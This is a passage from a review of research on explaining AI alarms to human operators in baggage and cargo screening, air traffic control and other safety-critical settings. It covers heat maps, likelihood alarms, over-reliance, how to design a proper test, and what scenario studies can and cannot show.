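These rates imply that the detector and the screeners together found roughly 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. Searching every item that set off an alarm would have caught 75%, assuming the searches were thorough. The frames did help with trays, where screeners found more bombs than the group without a detector. But in both conditions, screeners dismissed more bombs that the detector had flagged than they found among those it had missed.

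The screeners accepted only about half of the true alarms here, compared with 90–93% in the later experiment. A screener can often recognise an ordinary bomb from its wires, detonator and power source, but a laptop contains similar parts and hides the rest. A frame around the laptop gives the screener no way to tell whether the alarm is true. In the earlier cost example, an explanation had to support about 92% of true alarms before it was safe to release the other cartons, far more than the share accepted here.

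The rule would increase the number of searches. With a false alarm rate of 9%, the detector would flag about 90 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Screeners who resolved the alarms themselves would send only 7 to 12 of these to be searched, so the rule would add about 80 searches. If each search takes three minutes, an invented figure, the extra searches would take about four hours of staff time.

Better detectors reduce the number of unnecessary searches. Huegli and colleagues expect CT machines to bring the false alarm rate down to 5% or less, which would mean at most 50 searches per 1,000 harmless bags. They argue that airports could manage this without extra staff, although that must depend on how busy the checkpoint is. A passenger usually waits minutes for a search, but suspicious cargo can wait for days, so the case for the rule is stronger for cabin bags than for cargo.

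The rule also has a gap if the second screener only tests for traces of explosives, because that test would correctly clear the cheese but can't detect a knife. To catch the knife, someone has to search the whole bag or inspect the rest of the image.

### Showing how likely an alarm is to be right

If screeners do resolve alarms themselves, the display could show how strong the evidence is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulation of subway security, where participants looked for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. The detector was correct in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the group. Each participant judged 100 images with each of three kinds of alarm:

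- A binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe".
- A likelihood alarm displayed "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" or "Safe".
- In the third mode, the software hid every image it judged safe, and the participant checked only those marked "Danger".

The third mode, which Zhou calls automated decision, automates the decision to clear a bag, whereas the airport procedure described above automates the decision to search one.

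The extra messages contain useful information. The table shows how often a bag with each message contained a prohibited item, calculated from Zhou's settings.

| Message | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: Danger | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Binary: Safe | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Likelihood: Danger | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Likelihood: Warning | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Likelihood: Possible safe | 20% | 20% | 22% |
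| Likelihood: Safe | 9% | 5% | 2% |

With the 90% reliable detector, participants did significantly worse using the likelihood alarm than using the binary alarm (p = 0.003). Their average d′ with the likelihood alarm was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the detector alone. With the binary alarm, they did about 11% better than the detector. In theory, the likelihood alarm's extra messages shouldn't make anyone worse off, because users could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", which would turn it back into a binary alarm.

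Zhou attributes the result to confusion and stress from the additional messages, when people could have done well by following the detector. The wording may also have contributed, because "Possible safe" sounds reassuring but the message was wrong about one time in five. A percentage might have been clearer, but it would have to reflect the threat rate at a real checkpoint, where even "Danger" would nearly always be a false alarm.

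Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable detectors, and binary alarms or automatic clearing suit reliable ones. The advice for less reliable detectors has little support, because detection did not differ significantly between binary and likelihood alarms at 70% and 80% reliability. But participants working with the 70% detector said in interviews that they wanted more information and accepted that it would take longer.

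The case for automatic clearing is also weak, because Zhou left that mode out of the comparison of detection ability. At 90% reliability, the software would hide three of the 30 prohibited items in every 100 images, and no participant could find those. Participants still rated this mode the most trustworthy at that reliability. Only one of the 15 tests of trust ratings was significant. If the alarms made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about half the time.

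Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed data from only 18, six at each level of reliability. One was excluded for being less accurate than the detector, which is odd because the study's main finding is that people can do worse than the detector. The result is a useful warning against assuming that more detail helps, but the study is too small to settle which alarm an airport should buy.

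### Heat maps and similar examples

Another approach is to show what led the AI to its answer. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two such displays online with 280 people from the general population. One was a heat map, which darkened the X-ray image except for the area that had contributed most to the AI's answer. The other showed two similar items from the AI's training images, such as two other knives if the AI had detected a knife.

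Each participant judged 39 bags. The AI was right about the first 12, wrong about the next three, and right about the remaining 24. The three errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Wang and colleagues chose errors that were easy to see, so that participants would notice them without being told.

They also varied when the explanation appeared. Some participants saw it for every bag, some only for difficult bags, and some only when they asked. Two other groups saw no explanations. Participants first said whether they agreed with the AI. They could then open the bag to learn the correct answer, but had to wait 10 seconds before the next bag. A bonus for each correct answer and a 30-minute limit encouraged them to be accurate and quick.

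The two displays had similar effects when the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants who saw the heat map were less likely to agree with it than those who saw similar examples (odds ratio 0.30). For example, if 20 out of 100 people agreed with a wrong answer after seeing similar examples, about 7 out of 100 would agree after seeing the heat map. The heat map group also made more accurate final decisions about the three bags the AI got wrong.

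This makes sense for false alarms. If the AI mistakes an umbrella for a knife, the heat map highlights the umbrella, and the participant can see the mistake. The similar examples show two real knives, which makes the AI's answer seem better supported than it is. Examples might work better if they included harmless look-alikes. A screener could then compare a suspicious block with both an explosive and a piece of cheese.

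However, the heat map was not clearly better than no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw explanations for every bag and those who never saw any. The AI was right about 36 of the 39 bags, so a benefit when the AI was wrong could have been hard to detect. The evidence that heat maps work better than similar examples is stronger than the evidence that an airport should add either.

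False alarms in practice may also be less obvious. *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested 120 students with a detector that framed harmless objects. Some students saw framed objects that resembled guns or knives, while the others saw ones that did not. Average sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 with the look-alikes and 2.57 with the other objects. As detectors improve, the remaining mistakes may increasingly involve look-alikes, and a heat map over a convincing one would do little to help a screener notice the error.

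Misses are harder still to explain, because there is nothing to highlight. Wang and colleagues gave participants only a sentence saying that the AI had found no prohibited item, or nothing similar to one. Participants rarely asked for an explanation when the AI missed something but often did when it raised a false alarm. They also opened more bags after false alarms. The two kinds of error came with different explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the error from that of the explanation.

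Participants who saw misses later judged the AI to be less harmful than did participants who saw false alarms. At an airport, that judgment would be mistaken, because a missed weapon could lead to deaths, while a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. A screener's impression of a detector is therefore a poor substitute for its error rates.

Explanations on request produced more trust than explanations for every bag, but neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI differed significantly. The analysis also left out eight people who did not ask for explanations both before and after the errors. Higher trust alone is therefore not a reason to install a request button. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with TSA officers, which should show whether any of these results hold for professionals.

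### Teaching screeners how the detector works

Another option is to explain the detector during training. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a detector for prohibited items. They then tested the screeners' knowledge and asked them to explain why the detector had been right or wrong about particular X-ray images.

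The screeners given detailed information knew more facts about the detector, but they were no better at explaining its decisions. Knowing that a detector learns shapes from example images doesn't necessarily help someone see why it flagged a particular umbrella handle as a gun. The detailed information also didn't increase average trust. In that group, people who enjoyed working with technology tended to trust the detector more, so the same information may reassure some screeners and worry others.

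With about 16 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. But a larger experiment also found little benefit from a short written explanation. Chavaillaz and colleagues told half of their 120 students that the detector might confuse harmless objects with prohibited ones because they looked alike. The explanation did not improve detection, and it slowed those students from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds when a bag contained a threat. With a less reliable detector, they also took almost a second longer to clear a harmless bag.

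The extra second did not improve the students' detection. Such delays add up at a busy checkpoint, though they would be worth accepting if detection improved. A general warning that the detector makes mistakes gives people a reason to hesitate but doesn't show them which alarm to doubt.

Both research teams suggest more practical training. Staufer and colleagues propose discussing examples of the detector's decisions and letting screeners practise with it, while Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest interactive sessions with feedback. If a detector often flags cheese, a trainer could show screeners 20 cheese alarms and 20 real explosives, let them judge each one, and then point out the differences. The set should also include miscues, so that screeners practise searching the rest of the bag after recognising the cheese.

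### Why cargo images are harder to explain

In cargo, even the location of a threat can be unclear. A conventional X-ray image records how much radiation gets through the load at each point. For a narrow beam of a single energy, the share that gets through is

e<sup>−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + μ₃x₃ + …)</sup>

Each x is the thickness of one material in the beam's path, and each μ is how strongly that material absorbs X-rays. The image shows only the total in the brackets, so a thin sheet of metal and a thick stack of paper can produce the same shade, and the order of the objects doesn't affect it.

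A frame on a flat X-ray image of a pallet marks a column through the whole load. If the pallet is 1.2 metres deep, the suspicious object could be anywhere in that depth, and someone may have to unpack several cartons to find it. A second image from the side would narrow down the location, unless other goods hid the object from that angle.

Dense goods add to the problem because each extra layer absorbs the same fraction of the X-rays that reach it. If 10 centimetres of tightly packed goods let through one-tenth of the X-rays, 50 centimetres let through only one in 100,000. Dense areas of the image may then contain too little signal to show anything. A heat map should mark these areas as uninspected, because a screener could mistake a blank area for an all-clear.

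The objects are also small compared with the load. CASRA (2016), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes how customs officers look for irregularities and for differences between the image and the declared goods. This suggests explaining an alarm by comparing the image with the declaration, which would make little sense for a passenger's bag. The display could frame a dark patch and label it "dense block in a shipment declared as clothing". The screener could then check the paperwork and ask the shipper before opening the carton.

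Customs authorities are already interested in combining these sources. Slides from ALERT on automated image interpretation call for software that processes images together with declaration data, and for a single interface for automated and human interpretation. The WCO News article *Artificial intelligence based X-ray image analytics solution* describes Indian Customs' use of AI image analysis, and Smiths Detection's *Beyond the scan* promotes software that helps operators choose areas for a targeted physical inspection. An explanation used for targeted inspection has to guide the person who opens the load as well as the operator viewing the image.

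### What CT and neutrons can add

A CT scanner calculates how strongly each small region of the load absorbs X-rays, so it can separate objects that overlap in a flat image. A CT display could show the suspicious object in three dimensions, remove the surrounding cartons from view, and give the object's size and depth. An inspector could then go straight to the carton that holds the object instead of unpacking the whole pallet.

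Very dense cargo is still a problem for CT because too few X-rays may get through. Even with a sharper image, CT doesn't identify materials with certainty, because some harmless goods, such as cheese, can absorb X-rays in much the same way as explosives.

A tagged-neutron system sends fast neutrons, rather than X-rays, into the cargo. The atomic nuclei they hit give off gamma rays whose energies depend on the chemical element. The system also detects a particle created with each neutron, which reveals the neutron's direction and starting time. The software can then calculate how deep in the load the reaction took place from the time between the neutron's start and the gamma ray's arrival.

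*Integrating tagged neutron inspection with explainable AI for threat material identification* (Shahabinejad, Sudac and colleagues, 2026) describes two neural networks trained to identify materials such as explosives and drugs in sealed cargo containers. The networks use the amounts of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen at different depths. The system located and classified threat materials on their own and among other goods. The researchers used explainable AI to show how the networks reached their answers, and they present the system as a complement to X-rays.

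| Method | What an explanation could show | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat X-ray image | A suspicious area, and how dark it is | Depth, and which overlapping object caused the alarm |
| CT | The object's position, size, shape and absorption | Its chemical composition, and anything behind very dense goods |
| Tagged neutrons | Unusual amounts of carbon, nitrogen or oxygen at a certain depth | Whether a harmless material has a similar composition, and the effects of shielding and background noise |

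A message such as "high nitrogen and oxygen, 80 centimetres behind the door" would help a screener more than a list of the gamma rays that most influenced a neural network, which a physicist may want. Many explosives are rich in both elements, but so are some fertilisers, so the message should appear next to the declared contents. Declared fertiliser may explain the reading, although a smuggler could choose fertiliser for that reason. The alarm is much harder to dismiss if the declared contents are plastic toys.

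### No test with air cargo screeners

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explaining alarms helps air cargo screeners make better decisions. The closest work concerns alarms on customs images. Open Access Government (2017) describes a study by the ACXIS project, which trained and tested officers on cargo images from Dutch customs. The study simulated four detectors, three for particular kinds of target and one for anomalies in the container's structure. Each detected 75% of its targets and raised a false alarm on 25% of the images. Experts placed the alarms by hand because the real algorithms were still in development.

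When the fourth detector raises an alarm, the officer has a basic explanation, because the alarm means that something looks wrong with the container rather than the goods. But testing officers with different alarms does not test whether an explanation helps them judge an alarm. Researchers could test this by comparing a plain frame with one that also shows the mismatch with the declared goods, using the same cargo images and screeners.

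Until someone does this, designers have to rely on research on cabin bags. Those experiments are a poor model for cargo screening because participants made 15-second decisions without a cargo declaration to check, while a pallet may wait hours for a dog team. Miscues could be more harmful in cargo because a mixed pallet has far more places to hide a second object.

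## Testing whether an explanation improves decisions when the AI is wrong

To find out whether an explanation exposes the AI's mistakes or makes them more convincing, a designer has to measure the decisions that controllers or screeners make when the AI is wrong, not just ask which display they prefer.

### Three groups and three kinds of case

The smallest useful test has three groups. One works without AI, one sees the AI's alert, and one sees the alert with its explanation. All three judge the same cases, so that no group gets easier ones. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the explanation adds, and the group without AI shows whether the alert itself does harm. Without that group, researchers could call an explanation a success even though it undoes only half the harm the alert causes.

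The test cases should include some where the AI is right, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong. For a screener, a mediocre alarm might frame only one corner of a bomb, and a bad one might frame a block of cheese. For a controller, mediocre advice might keep two aircraft apart but send one on a needless detour, while bad advice might send one towards a third aircraft.

Suppose each group judges the same 100 X-ray images. The table gives invented results, as the share of decisions that are correct.

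| | Images | Operator alone | With alert | With alert and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| AI mediocre | 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI badly wrong | 10 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| All images | 100 | 79% | 84% | 86% |

The bottom row shows that the explanation improves decisions overall. But when the AI is badly wrong, operators are right only three times out of ten with the explanation, compared with eight out of ten on their own. Compared with the alert alone, the explanation leads to four more correct decisions where the AI is right and two fewer where it is badly wrong. If a mistake does more than twice as much harm when the AI is badly wrong as when it is right, the explanation does more harm than good. Even the average gain in correct decisions would disappear if the AI were badly wrong more than a quarter as often as it was right.

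The number of cases where the AI is badly wrong also limits what the test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% correct on those cases, a researcher needs about 290 decisions in each group. If every screener judges ten such cases, each group needs at least 29 screeners, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Showing each person more AI errors reduces the number of screeners needed, but participants may then notice that the AI is poor and stop relying on it.

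### The same pattern with real people

A dermatology study produced results much like the invented ones. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

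| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text explanation helped more on average than any other format, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it did significantly more harm than the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.035). If the gains and losses per image stayed the same, people given the text would do worse than people with no AI if the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

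Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, but the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes the small change to the physicians' expertise. Better evidence that expertise protects against wrong predictions is that 320 medical students did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

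### Nurses and the red bar

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested explanations on a task closer to a controller's, recognising an emergency before it happens. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the set-up. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions:

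- no AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

This is the three-group test with a useful addition, the explanation without the alert.

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall of 100% means they could no longer tell them apart. For example, if people without AI gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a fall of 120% would mean they rated the other patients slightly higher than the emergencies.

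Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. This happened even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. A small, accurate explanation is therefore unlikely to counteract a large, wrong alert.

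The study also shows why testing the AI and the people separately isn't enough. The algorithm's misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge some cases they otherwise handled easily. Separate tests could have suggested that the nurses would catch the algorithm's mistakes in those cases. Morey and colleagues therefore set two minimum requirements: measuring people and AI together, and using challenging cases that produce strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

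They admit that such tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They also develop the testing method they recommend, though their case for the two requirements doesn't depend on it. The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about how much long experience protects people.

### A small average benefit

Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles in a meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The experiments involved choices with a right and a wrong answer, and Haag made two comparisons.

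| People with explained AI compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI but no explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effect is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a random person with an AI that explains its predictions scores higher than a random person without support about 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that a person with an explanation scores higher than a person with only the AI's prediction about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

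The larger figure includes the benefit of the AI's prediction. A vendor who compared screeners given explained alarms with unaided screeners could therefore advertise a large gain even if the explanations contributed nothing.

Even the small added gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, researchers remove participants afterwards or don't explain how they assigned people to groups. Compared with AI alone, the average effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk experiments, which was not statistically significant, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The comparison with no support showed no such pattern, so there is much stronger evidence for the benefit of AI than for the added benefit of explanations.

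Explanations could affect decisions even when their average effect is near zero. Haag's measure is the share of all decisions that were correct, so a gain where the AI was right could cancel out a loss where it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the average, but the dermatology results suggest that it can matter a lot for particular kinds of case.

### Accuracy, agreement and trust in a drone study

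*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning. Each reviewed 20 of the system's verdicts after the event, of which 14 were correct and six were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, another could also open a dashboard of charts, and the third could question a language model that drew on the same analyses as the dashboard.

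| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Self-reliance measures how often participants kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. It fell sharply with both kinds of explanation, even though accuracy rose. Participants using the conversational interface were hardly any more accurate than someone who accepted every AI verdict, who would have scored 0.70.

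The accuracy figures cover all 20 alerts together. But if each decision was simply whether to accept or reject the verdict, the share of wrong verdicts that participants accepted can be estimated:

wrong verdicts accepted = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The 0.3 is the share of verdicts that were wrong, and the 0.6 is twice that. The formula gives the share of wrong verdicts that people accepted, which is 70% for the verdict-only and dashboard groups and 80% for the conversation group. The share of correct verdicts accepted rises from about 76% with the verdict alone to 93% with either interface. On these estimates, the dashboard led people to accept more correct verdicts but not more wrong ones overall, while the conversation led them to accept more of both.

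That result is more favorable to the dashboard than its self-reliance score suggests. The result and the score could both be accurate if some people abandoned correct answers while others, who had at first agreed with a wrong verdict, used the charts to find the mistake. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts would have settled the question.

Trust ratings would not have revealed any of this. Participants rated their trust almost the same with the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), yet their self-reliance was very different. A trust rating measures a general attitude to the system, but an operator needs to know which alert to doubt. High trust is also reasonable if the system is usually right.

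How much people like an explanation is no better a measure of whether it improves their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), healthcare professionals generally liked explanations of AI advice on staffing, but the explanations had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice or how confident they were.

### When people correct only part of an error

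Operators can also partly follow a wrong output. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, a 2026 article led from Saarland University, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to evaluate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores.

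Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, participants who had explanations stayed closer to those scores. To take an invented example, if an applicant who deserves 80 gets a score of 48, someone without an explanation might raise it to 70, and someone with one only to 60. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, that an explanation would draw attention to the mismatch between the score and the CV.

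Controllers often adjust the advice they get from software. If the software proposes a turn that is 20 degrees too small, one controller might add 20 degrees and another only 5. A test that recorded only whether they changed the advice would count the two responses as the same.

### Where heat maps helped inspectors

The best results for explanations come from two earlier experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and half also saw a heat map of the image areas that contributed to the score.

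| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to items with and without a defect or lesion, improved significantly in both experiments, and people with heat maps were no slower. The factory workers also found 93% of the defective boards, up from 82%. These are substantial gains for experienced people doing realistic work, and the small average in Haag's meta-analysis isn't a good reason to dismiss them.

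With heat maps, the factory workers overruled more of the AI's wrong outputs than they did without them, while the radiologists overruled fewer. One likely reason is that the workers could check the heat map against a picture of a faultless board. If the map marked a component that looked like the one in the picture, the AI was probably wrong. Radiologists had no such picture, and a lung lesion can be small and hard to see.

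Most airport images are more like the chest X-ray, because nobody has a picture of how a particular passenger's bag should look. Some cargo is more like the circuit board. If a company ships identical cartons every week, the display could show last week's image next to today's.

The evidence about mistakes is limited in both experiments, though. The AI's published detection rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Five different mistakes might have produced a different result, and Senoner and colleagues report the radiologists' drop without a significance test. Nobody in either experiment worked without AI, so the results don't show whether the score alone had made people worse. Workers who saw only the score didn't get the full benefit of the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards by itself, well above theirs.

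An explanation that points to the wrong place can lead people to worse decisions even when the image is easy to check. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports a simulation of inspection in a chocolate factory, where any irregularity in a neat tray of bars is a fault. The AI's highlights made people faster, and helped them when the marked spot was the fault. When the highlight marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people did worse than with the AI's verdict alone.

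Eye tracking showed that participants spent less time searching the rest of the tray and looked at the fault less often. This supports the suspicion that miscues in baggage images end the search early. A test should therefore include cases where the AI is right that something is wrong but its explanation marks the wrong spot. Counting these cases simply as correct AI outputs will hide the harm.

### Remedies for over-reliance and their costs

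One remedy is to have operators judge the case before seeing the AI's output. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing the output first, and counted as deferential any participant who was never right when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, showing the output first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though the increase was not significant after statistical adjustments. Among physicians who saw the language model's text, it raised the share by 19 points. Judging first is promising but unproven, because final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

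Having people decide before they see the AI's answer takes time. A checkpoint could hide the frame for the first few seconds, which would add little delay if screeners spent those seconds on a search they had to do anyway. Air traffic control can't delay a short-term conflict alert this way, because the alert exists to catch what the controller has missed. With a planning tool that finds a conflict six minutes ahead, the controller could first choose a solution and then compare it with the software's. Some people may also stick to their first answer when the AI correctly disagrees.

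Another option is to show evidence both for and against the alert. Xu and colleagues suggest that clinicians who disagree with the AI be shown conflicting features. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a related proposal in which users would give their own diagnosis first and the AI would then suggest other conditions to consider. The dermatology study tested neither idea.

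An X-ray display might show the message "density matches an explosive, but no detonator found". This could help a screener recognize a false alarm, but it could also lead them to clear a bag containing a real bomb whose detonator is hidden behind a laptop battery. Routinely showing evidence against an alarm would make it harder to reach the 92% support rate for true alarms that the earlier cost example required. The evidence would also have to be prominent, since the nurses' annotations had so little effect next to a red bar.

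Showing the AI's uncertainty carries a similar risk. Rollwagen and colleagues found that users often misread the ranges around staffing forecasts, and that the ranges reduced users' confidence. Designers should check that operators can explain what such a display means before testing whether it improves their decisions.

Providing explanations on request, as with the "Why?" button one controller proposed, doesn't ensure that anyone checks the evidence. Both interfaces in the drone study showed explanations on request, and self-reliance still fell. The test should record who opened the explanation and when, because an explanation can't have helped or misled someone who didn't open it.

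Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people pause and verify the evidence before they accept an answer. For example, a screener might have to mark the object that caused the alarm and confirm that they searched the rest of the bag. If this took three seconds per alarm, a checkpoint with 100 alarms an hour would spend five minutes of staff time on it each hour. The greater danger is that after a few hundred false alarms, screeners would confirm the search without doing it. A short test would probably miss this, so researchers should measure the effect again after several weeks of use.

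## Judging what a scenario study shows about real operations

Almost every experiment on explaining alerts is a scenario study, in which people make decisions in a described or simulated situation without real consequences. Whether the results hold in a control room or at a checkpoint depends on what the researchers measured and how closely they reproduced the job.

### From written scenarios to operational records

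The table orders five kinds of evidence by how close they come to real work, and shows what each can establish.

| Evidence | Preference | Understanding | Choice | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | What people expect to want | Only of examples they have to interpret | What they say they would do | Nothing | Nothing |
| Online image task | What they like after brief use | Yes, with test questions | Yes, at no risk to anyone | Differences between displays | Mistakes on the test images |
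| Simulator with professionals | What they like in realistic work | Yes | Yes, in staged situations | Yes, if the workload is realistic | Dangerous mistakes, if they are common |
| Shadow trial beside live work | What they like after weeks of use | Yes, of real cases | What they would have done | Time to reach a judgement | How often the AI is wrong in real use |
| Operational records | Which features staff use | Very little | Yes | Yes | Incidents and near misses, over long periods |

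The eight controllers read a scenario and said when they would want an explanation. Their answers are a good source of design ideas, but someone who expects to read an explanation may not look at it when three pilots are calling. An online image task records what people do. In a simulator, the traffic also keeps moving while the controller reads, so reading takes time away from managing it, as it does at work.

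Even in a simulator study, participants may not have to act on their decisions. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots in a flight simulator handled an incident with the help of an AI system that recommended where to divert. They had to announce which airport they would choose but didn't have to fly there. This kind of study doesn't show whether the pilot could have carried out the choice.

In a shadow trial, the system analyses live traffic or real bags, but its output goes to someone who isn't in charge of them. A controller in the next room could judge the AI's advice for weeks without affecting any flights. This shows how often the AI is wrong on an ordinary day and whether a professional notices, but not what would happen if the advice were accepted. If the observer would have turned an aircraft and the working controller didn't, the traffic on the screen soon stops matching the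 observer's plan.

Operational records show what people really did. According to Gaube and colleagues, air traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including their voice communications with pilots and supervisors. An air navigation provider could use these logs to compare response times before and after adding explanations to an alert. But traffic, staffing and software also change over time, and the log may not show whether anyone read the explanation. Introducing explanations in randomly chosen sectors first would be a fairer test. A carefully randomised simulator experiment can be better evidence than a careless before-and-after comparison of real operations, so the order in the table is only a rough guide.

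Some evidence on timing already comes from records, including Aveneau and colleagues' 180 incidents and the cargo delays that Nowakowski and Ryczyński measured. Neither study tested explanations, and no published shadow trial or analysis of operational records appears to have tested them for controllers or screeners.

Safety is the hardest thing to establish because dangerous mistakes are rare. If something never happens in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If 30 controllers each handle ten true conflict alerts in a simulator and none reacts dangerously late, the true rate of such reactions could still be about one in 100. In the earlier conflict-alert example, one late reaction per 1,000 true alerts was enough to outweigh the benefit of exposing false alerts. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 true alerts without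 a late reaction.

### No study of both controllers and cargo screeners

No published study appears to have given participants both an air traffic control scenario and a cargo-screening scenario while varying the explanation or the delay of an investigation. Researchers have studied the two settings separately.

A combined study could test whether people rely more on an explanation when checking the alert is slow. Researchers could give controllers the traffic scenario and screeners the cargo scenario, then vary the explanation and how long checking takes independently within each profession. This would be better than giving both scenarios to the same members of the public. That design would be cheaper, but the two tasks differ in time pressure, stakes and familiarity, so nobody could tell which of these caused a difference in the results.

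The nearest published comparison is of public attitudes to AI in air traffic control and in driving. Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, surveyed a representative sample of 988 UK residents. Each participant read about an AI that was either a tool that analysed information for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager that acted alone. Participants rated their trust in the human and the AI from 1 to 10, and how much they would blame each for a failure. They rated their trust again after reading that the failure had been fixed.

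When the AI was a tool, the researchers' statistical model gave average trust of 8.8 for the controller and 6.3 for the AI. After a failure, these averages fell to 7.3 and 5.0, so trust in a controller who had just made a mistake was still higher than initial trust in the AI. The initial gap was smaller for driving, with trust at 7.7 for the human and 5.9 for the AI.

People blamed the AI more than the human when the AI was a tool or a manager, but they blamed the human supervisor more when the AI was a trainee. In a separate sample, 301 people on average wanted an AI controller to be safer than about 75% of human controllers before they would choose to travel with it.

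These attitudes may influence whether governments and airlines accept AI in the control room. They don't show whether a controller will notice a wrong alert, since the participants never had to judge one. Even operators' attitudes can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues with screeners and students, students who rated the detector as more trustworthy complied with more of its alarms (a correlation of 0.56). Among screeners, the correlation was almost zero (−0.06). These figures are rough because they come from only 15 students and 12 screeners, but they are a reason to measure how screeners respond to alarms instead of asking how much they trust the detector.

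The survey's results on blame could still matter to controllers. Someone who supervises an AI and expects to take the blame for its mistakes may override it more often, or may follow it so they have an excuse. A scenario study in which nobody gets blamed can't show which of these happens.

### When threats are rare

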